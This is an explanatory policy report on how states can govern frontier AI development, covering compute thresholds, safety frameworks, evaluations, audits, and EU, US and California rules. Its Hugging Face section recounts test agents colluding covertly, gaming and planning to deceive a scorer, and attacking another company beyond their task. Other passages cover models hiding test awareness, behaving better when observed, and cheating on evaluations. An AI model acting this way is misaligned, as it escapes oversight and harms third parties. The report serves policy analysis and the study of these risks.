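# Governing frontier AI development: policy options, international dialogues and the problem of coordination between states

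## What is frontier AI, and at which points can its development be governed?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Unlike software built for a single job, such as reading mammograms, the same frontier model can hold a conversation, write computer code, solve mathematics problems and operate a computer on someone's behalf. In November 2026 the leaders were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, going by the capability index cited in *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. The frontier moves quickly, and both models will probably look ordinary in a year or two.

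A developer is the institution that trains such a model, and it is nearly always a company. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first assessment from a panel set up by the General Assembly. Firms therefore make most of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Governing frontier AI means giving public authorities some influence over those decisions, so governments need to know at which points in the process they can monitor development and intervene.

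### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers train it by feeding it examples and adjusting the numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts its theoretical speed at 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The largest training run in an overview by Epoch AI, that of xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). At full theoretical speed, Colossus would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, for that run. It would need longer in practice because real training never sustains that speed. Newer models have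 probably passed Grok 4, because the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because more compute has so far gone together with more ability. They therefore use compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. But a fixed threshold becomes worse at singling out frontier models over time. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, in February 2025. If the trend holds, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, most of them well behind the frontier by then.

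Compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries, attributes much of the recent progress to techniques applied after the main training run and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. It also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, but it can reproduce last year's frontier abilities in a model that costs far less to make.

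### From the chip to the release

Making a frontier model starts with chips, the part of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers. The United Nations panel found that one supplier holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in Europe for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia for manufacturing the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing them. A government with authority over one of these firms can count what it sells and license or refuse the sale.

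The data centre is the next point at which a state can intervene. A site that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Even at about a third of that power, Colossus in early 2025 used as much electricity as 250,000 households and held about $7 billion of hardware. Sites this large are hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images and permits. A state can withhold planning permission or a grid connection. It can also question the cloud companies that rent out the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

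Training has two main parts. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text, images and other data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and with feedback that rewards good answers, which takes less compute and more human labour. An authority could detect a large run from outside, or require the developer to report it, but could not tell what the model is learning, which even the developer cannot fully predict.

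Developers test their models before or after release with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, especially its dangerous abilities. The UN panel found that government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share, and that the companies being evaluated largely design the methods. A state could insist on running its own tests, but according to the panel, most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to do so. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, a problem that better access for inspectors would not remove.

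Developers use a model internally before releasing it, and sometimes instead of releasing it. Bengio and colleagues identify internally deployed systems as the ones outsiders know least about. Unless a law requires developers to report these models, a government may not learn that a given model exists.

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights, the model's trained parameters, and let customers use the model over the internet. The developer can then monitor for abuse, fix faults and cut off users, and authorities have a single company to deal with. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which cannot be undone. Users can then keep their data on their own machines, and no foreign supplier can revoke their access. But they can also remove the safeguards, and the developer has almost no power to prevent misuse, so a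 government's last useful chance to intervene is before the weights are published.

### Who has the computing power

According to the UN panel, the United States hosts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China hosts 15%, and the rest of the world hosts 10%. Pilz and colleagues found the same US and Chinese shares in data from March 2025. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, although they think the split is broadly representative. A supercomputer's location also does not determine who uses it, since many owners rent out remote access.

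Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Its median estimates of the compute used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip. That is a little under two-fifths of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide, according to a separate Epoch AI estimate. A rule for every large data centre would therefore cover much activity unrelated to frontier AI, while a rule for only these five developers would leave out a lot of capacity that a newcomer could rent.

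China is closer to the United States in AI models than in computing hardware. Chinese institutions produced 35 notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 13 from the rest of the world, though the number of models is a poor measure of their quality. The hardware gap remains wide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

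Two countries host nearly all the leading developers, and neither can set rules for the other's, so governing frontier AI also involves diplomacy. Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track 2 talks include only private experts, who can speak freely but cannot commit a state to anything.

### The dangers that governance aims at

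The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a person uses a working model to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They could not say whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, but the tests did not show that they would.

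AI can cause accidents even when nobody intends harm. Models produce made-up facts and faulty code, and when an agent makes the mistake, a human has less chance to catch it before it does damage. Current remedies make failures less frequent, but they do not make models reliable enough for a hospital or a power grid. Researchers have also raised the concern that thousands of copies of one model may fail in the same way at the same time, though Bengio and colleagues found little empirical evidence on this so far.

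Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and they name three conditions for it. The systems must be able to undermine control, tend to do so, and be deployed with the access and permissions to cause harm. The tendency can arise from ordinary training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made a system better at convincing its evaluators that its answers were right without making the answers more accurate.

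Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not cause loss of control, because agents failed at long tasks and had shown only parts of the relevant behaviour in laboratories.

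### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, gives the fullest independent account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had received tasks that were impossible because of an oversight by the test's designers.

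On 8 July one of these agents set up a message board on their shared infrastructure. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had found a way to generate the passing answer to any task. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they set about deceiving it. As part of this, one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents sacrificed their own runs to gather information for the group. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined it. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and many took part after recognising in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

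All three conditions for loss of control were present to some degree. The agents could plan together over days, which weakens the judgement a few months earlier that they could not do sustained work. They pursued a passing score in ways nobody intended, and they had enough access to reach other companies' systems. The episode still falls well short of the severe scenario. The agents were trying to pass a test and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, and most of the activity died away when many of the runs ended on 12 July. The investigators do not know why those runs ended, so there is little basis for saying that people stepped in.

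Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July, according to the software developer Simon Willison. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported.

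The timing matters most for governance. The harm came during testing, so an authority that checked models at release would have been too late. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal OpenAI model and only about 5% to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders know what they do about the agents' reasoning largely because OpenAI gave three researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them for the assessment, but it set the dates they could examine, excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the scope and could redact non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they acknowledge that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls in drafting the report.

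## What can a government require of a developer, and how well do the tools work?

Most of the tools available to a government require a developer to disclose information, such as its plans, test results or accidents. A few go further, either by letting an authority ban a model or by making the developer pay for the damage its model causes. Lawmakers also have to decide which developers each tool applies to.

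### Deciding whom a rule covers

With a compute threshold, a developer knows before training starts whether the rule will apply, but lawmakers have to keep raising the threshold as ordinary models reach it.

A capability threshold applies once a model can do a specified thing, such as break into a company's network without human help. This tracks the danger more closely, but nobody knows which models the rule covers until they have been tested. The developer usually does the testing, and it can escape the duties by not testing thoroughly.

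A revenue threshold exempts companies whose annual sales fall below a set sum. Accountants can check it, and it spares universities and start-ups. But sales are a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. The threshold would exempt a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell, and would not exempt a large retailer that trains a mediocre model.

Lawmakers can combine three criteria, using compute to decide which developers have to test their models, test results to decide what precautions they have to take, and revenue to decide which of them have to do the most expensive paperwork.

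### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published document saying which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if they appear. Its core is a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model reaches a certain level of skill at designing pathogens, the developer will hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. A government can require a developer to publish a framework, follow it and explain any changes. Anyone can then read the commitments, and an authority can fine the developer for breaking them if the wording is firm enough to establish a breach.

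Developers' safety frameworks are often worded too loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Most developers scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already thought of, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The frameworks qualify major decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to say that a developer has broken its word.

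The standard is harsh because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a developer that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore has causes other than the field's youth.

Developers also revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments across twelve revisions, using every public version of the twelve frameworks that Zhu could retrieve. For eight of these revisions, the developer had published some account of what it changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, such as changes to a commitment's scope, trigger or strength. A reader relying on the developer's account could not have identified 64% of them. The figure falls to 30% if a change counts as disclosed when the account mentioned the general kind of commitment affected.

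Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for models "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research relative to 2020–2024 rates. The new version dropped the number and the dates, and the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". Of the changes that weakened a commitment, 70% went unidentified, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthening, that share falls to a little under half of all changes. The coding also has a weakness, because Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first pass and no human except Zhu coded independently. In any case, the remedy he proposes would take developers little work. They would have to list every material change and its direction, which a marked-up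 copy of the old text largely achieves.

These two studies examine what developers write, and there is less evidence about what they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research finding that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

### Capability evaluations before release

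An evaluation duty requires a developer to let evaluators, either its own or the government's, try to draw out the most dangerous things a model can do. The evaluators have to try hard, with good prompts and tools, because careless testing underestimates the model's abilities. If the model exceeds a set limit, the developer must delay the release until it has dealt with the problem.

The developer sees all the test results, the authority sees what the law entitles it to see, and the public may see nothing. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but did not publish it. Test questions are reasonably kept secret because a model could otherwise see them in training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence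 of test questions leaking into training data for about half of 31 models. That risk does not justify hiding what the tests measure or what score counts as a failure.

Models also cheat on tests. CAISI, the US government's AI safety institute, had too many test transcripts for people to read, so it used other language models to compare them with a list of known tricks and score them for cheating. This makes large-scale checking possible, but the results are only as reliable as the reviewing models.

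Models increasingly recognise tests, which is a harder problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The probes scored above 0.7 for all six models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models therefore carried usable information about whether they were in a test, but this does not show that they acted on it.

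Evaluators also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a comparison of two Anthropic models by Britain's AI Security Institute. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility of a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the problem was going away.

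The same paper reviews evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changes how often it acts covertly, and models that voice such thoughts often behave more safely. Tests may therefore make a model look safer than it is. This matters most for tests of behaviour, which a model can pass by behaving well while observed. To hide an ability, it would have to underperform on purpose. In both kinds of test, a result that reveals a problem is stronger evidence than one that doesn't.

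Researchers disagree about the remedy. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants to sample models' behaviour when they do not detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit laboratory Transluce, objects that sampling real use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, so a government would need tests before release as well as monitoring afterwards.

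### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas an ordinary evaluation leads to action only if someone finds a danger. The developer must submit a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. A reviewer then looks for gaps in the argument. If it fails, the developer has to repair the system, restrict its use or withhold it.

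Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for frontier AI typically rely on three kinds of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment). As models improve, inability arguments become harder to make, and developers have to rely on the other two.

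All three arguments share the weaknesses of the tests they rely on. An inability argument fails if the model hid its skill, and a control argument fails if real attackers are more inventive than the testers. Alignment arguments are weakened most when models can recognise that they are being tested, because the main evidence for these arguments is good behaviour under observation. A more ordinary risk is that the developer writes the case, knows far more than the reviewer and wants a particular conclusion.

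### An invented model, from training to release

Suppose that a company called Northlight trains a model called Heron on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and achieves 40% of that in practice. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the training compute is

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The law in this example sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Northlight can calculate how much compute Heron will use before training starts, and it notifies the authority that it will have to test Heron before release.

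For the cyber evaluation, the testers give Heron 20 simulated company networks to attack. The limit is a 10% success rate, so Heron may break into at most two, but it breaks into seven. Northlight can no longer argue that Heron is incapable of such attacks and has to fix the problem before release.

The company trains Heron to refuse such requests, adds a second model that blocks suspicious ones, and reserves the strongest security functions for customers it has vetted. Outside testers spend three weeks trying to get past these safeguards on 20 new networks and succeed once. Northlight submits a safety case based on a control argument. The authority accepts it on condition that the company monitors use and reports any breach.

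One success in 20 is less reassuring than it looks. If Heron's safeguards were much worse and the true success rate was 20%, double the limit, it would still have about a 21% chance of passing with two or fewer successes in 20 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. With 200 networks and a limit of 20 successes, it would pass less than one time in a thousand. A law that requires "testing" without saying how much lets the developer choose the number of attempts.

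The fix also left Heron's underlying ability intact. If Northlight published the weights, users could remove the safeguards and the control argument would no longer hold. Northlight's own engineers could have been using the unrepaired Heron every day during the weeks it took to fix.

### Models that never leave the company

Under a rule tied to release, those engineers would have broken no law, and neither would Northlight if it kept Heron for its own research indefinitely and never tested it. But models can cause harm before they are released. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face.

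A legislature can make the duties apply earlier, such as when training compute passes the threshold or when employees first use the model for real work. It can also require developers to report regularly on their most capable models, released or not. Employees often try out a model while training continues, so the law would need to define "first use" carefully. An authority would also depend on the developer to declare models that nobody outside the company has seen, which makes other sources of information valuable.

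Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority about serious events within a fixed time, and penalise it if it reports late or not at all. The authority can then warn others and spot patterns that no single company would notice. But a developer can only report what it detects and recognises as serious. A duty to report only actual harm would not have covered the alert that OpenAI's staff looked into two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Extending the duty to near misses might have covered it, but would also lead to many trivial reports.

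Whistleblower protection helps when a developer knows about a problem but does not disclose it. The law forbids companies to punish employees who take concerns to an authority, and a company that retaliates may have to reinstate them or pay compensation. This places little burden on an honest developer. The main flaw is that many such laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, while much dangerous conduct in AI development is still legal. The law may also not cover contractors, and in an industry with few leading employers, a person who wins in court may still struggle to find another job.

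Security requirements for model weights are meant to prevent theft, which would undo most other precautions because a thief could run the model without safeguards or monitoring. A government can require strict limits on who may copy the files, encryption, and mock attacks by outside specialists. Inspection findings have to stay confidential because they show where the defences are weak. An authority can order repairs after a failed inspection, but it can't recover stolen weights. A determined foreign intelligence service might steal the weights even from a company that meets every requirement. Companies have also kept their promises on weight security less well than their others.

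### Independent audits

In an audit, outside experts check a developer's claims with access to its records, systems and staff. They report to the developer's board, to an authority or to the public. Depending on the law, a bad report might lead to repairs, a fine or a halt to release.

Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also aim to have independent board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it isn't legally binding.

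Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedding evaluators in the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could publish their findings, and Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves any right to redact has already failed on safety. He also thinks access to people matters more than access to documents, since a million files can be as useless to an auditor as none. Yet auditors who share an office with the staff may come to see them as friends, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

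The dispute over publication has already begun. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, set out conditions for embedding evaluators in the two companies. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets. A statute could settle this by requiring the full report to go to an authority and a shorter version to the public.

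Technology can remove some of developers' excuses for refusing access to evaluators. Trask and colleagues tested a Google model without showing the evaluators its weights or showing Google the test questions. Both sides encrypted their material and sent it to a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts everything in its memory and issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checked the fingerprint before sending anything, and only summary results came out. The computing overhead was below 5%.

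The pilot used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so an evaluator who distrusted Google would have wanted a different host. Secrecy also does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

Developers can also audit one another, and they have expertise that governments lack. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025. In 2026 they came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, says the agreement would have been legally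 binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through the usual programming interface and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

Mutual testing of this kind might find flaws that a developer's own staff had overlooked, but the terms excluded unreleased models, so it would not have covered the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Rivals gain from exposing each other's faults, but they may also test leniently in the hope of similar treatment.

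There is no shared standard yet for what a rigorous audit involves, and one would help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating an industry body to write one, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, but the companies would then be setting the standard for their own audits.

### Licensing and liability

Licensing is the strongest of the tools. A developer must get permission before it trains or releases a model above some threshold, much as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. The regulator sees the evidence in advance and can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it later. A developer that proceeds without a licence commits an offence even if nobody gets hurt.

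Licensing works only if the authority can judge applications well. An authority without technical staff will either approve whatever it receives or delay everything, and one that hires from the industry may come to share the industry's view. A licence required only for release would not cover a developer's internal use of a model before then, so the permission would have to cover training or first use. If the authority could refuse permission to train models above a certain size, licensing would amount to a cap on capability.

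Liability rules let a developer decide how to act, then require it to compensate people whom its model harms. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they need only show that the model caused the harm. The prospect of paying compensation gives the developer a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of, and insurers may also demand precautions. Courts can force companies to hand over internal documents, so the public may learn a great deal, though usually years later.

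Liability suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare, enormous ones, for which a government has to act in advance. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so a disaster that would cost ten times its value deters it no more than one that would bankrupt it. Causation is also hard to prove when a criminal used the model, or when somebody else had modified an open-weight version.

### Objections and replies

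Critics say that these requirements are too much of a burden. The direct costs look manageable for a company that can afford tens of thousands of chips, and a threshold can exempt everyone else. Delay is a more serious problem. A leading model could lose its lead during three months of repairs, and users would wait longer for its benefits. A government can shorten the delay by starting tests during training and setting deadlines for its own reviewers. It can't rule out delay entirely, because developers would have little reason to fix anything if a test could never hold up a release.

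Others worry that regulation protects large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than a newcomer can. This is a strong objection to licensing, and to an industry standards body run by three of the leading firms. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and small companies would have to compete for these scarce experts. Revenue thresholds and publicly funded testing would help. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because their models can also be dangerous. Whistleblower protection and incident reporting cost little enough to require of almost every developer.

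The strongest objection to rules is that they come too early. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Several tools have already shown flaws that a statute written in 2024 could have locked in, for example by treating a passed behavioural test as proof of safety.

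The tools differ in how much regulators need to know before using them. A licensing authority has to know what a safe model looks like, but regulators can require incident reports, lists of framework changes and access for auditors without knowing that. These measures also produce the evidence that later rules would need. Lawmakers who fear acting too early therefore have good reason to start with them and to give anything stricter an expiry date.

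## What do the rules in force in the United States, Europe and China demand?

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules for developers of frontier AI. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so the binding duties there come from the states, above all California. China closely supervises public AI services, mainly for the content they produce, but addresses the most serious dangers only through voluntary guidance.

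### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for most AI systems according to their use, with heavy duties in "high-risk" fields such as hiring and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models whatever their use, and its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies. That is a fiftieth of the estimated compute for Grok 4, so the class includes many models well behind the frontier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that the model is an exception.

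Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models. It must also protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

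The article does not define what counts as an adequate evaluation. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other developers have to persuade the AI Office by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

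Under that chapter, signatories have to send their safety framework to the AI Office, which can question it. For each model, they examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept and justify the release in a report to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary of the framework and the report. Signatories also have to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed or they can't find anyone qualified.

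The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the EU's permission to release a model, so the Commission can block one only by stepping in with evidence. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

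The Act is least clear about models that a developer has not released. Article 55 covers risks from development, yet Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A recital, which guides courts without binding them, also exempts purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, which suggests that a developer preparing a model for sale already has duties. A developer that does not plan to release its model has a better case for exemption.

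### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, listed in the official register as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The main change was to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems inside regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules were delayed because the technical standards companies needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes.

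Frontier developers' duties for general-purpose models, including those on reporting and systemic risk, kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. The Omnibus also clarified who supervises a company that makes both a model and a product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the AI Office supervises both, although national authorities keep control in areas such as policing, border management, the courts and finance. This should spare the larger developers from having to deal with 27 national interpretations of the rules, but it gives one office a great deal of work.

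### Washington: voluntary on paper

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out a process for giving the government early access to frontier models. The order has officials run classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

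Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, shorten this to 30 days before public release, but the order's wording allows for an earlier stage. The government would see the model first, then selected partners such as operators of critical infrastructure, and later the public. Defenders could use the interval to find and patch flaws before attackers get the model.

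Every step is optional for the developer, and under Section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The criterion for a covered frontier model is also narrow, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify.

The order also leaves the role of the government's own testers unclear. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements to evaluate models before deployment with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Yet Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and only a consultative role to CAISI's parent body. They could not tell whether the new access scheme would feed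 into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. The order gave officials 60 days to design the scheme. The White House has not published its August framework, so outsiders have little information to settle the question.

In practice the government has been less hands-off than the order suggests. In mid-2026 it held back Anthropic's latest models. Section 3 of the order cannot have authorised a compulsory hold, given what section 3(c) rules out. In an essay of 1 July (listed by Tanner and colleagues), Kerry, a Brookings Institution fellow, called the hold an "embargo" and argued that it damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI. Five months later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The White House had meanwhile said on social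 media that it was not overseeing AI models, and called such oversight "government overreach".

A government can get developers to comply without a licensing law because they need things from it, such as contracts. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The order has little to do with safety, but it indicates how much pressure a large customer can apply. Informal approval can also be fast, which is useful when models change every few months. But it does not have to include published criteria, a deadline or a right of appeal, and a later administration can drop it without a vote.

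### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, which provides some of the disclosure that Zhu found missing. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, covering their assessments of catastrophic risk and any use of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion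 in damage. The harm must result from certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

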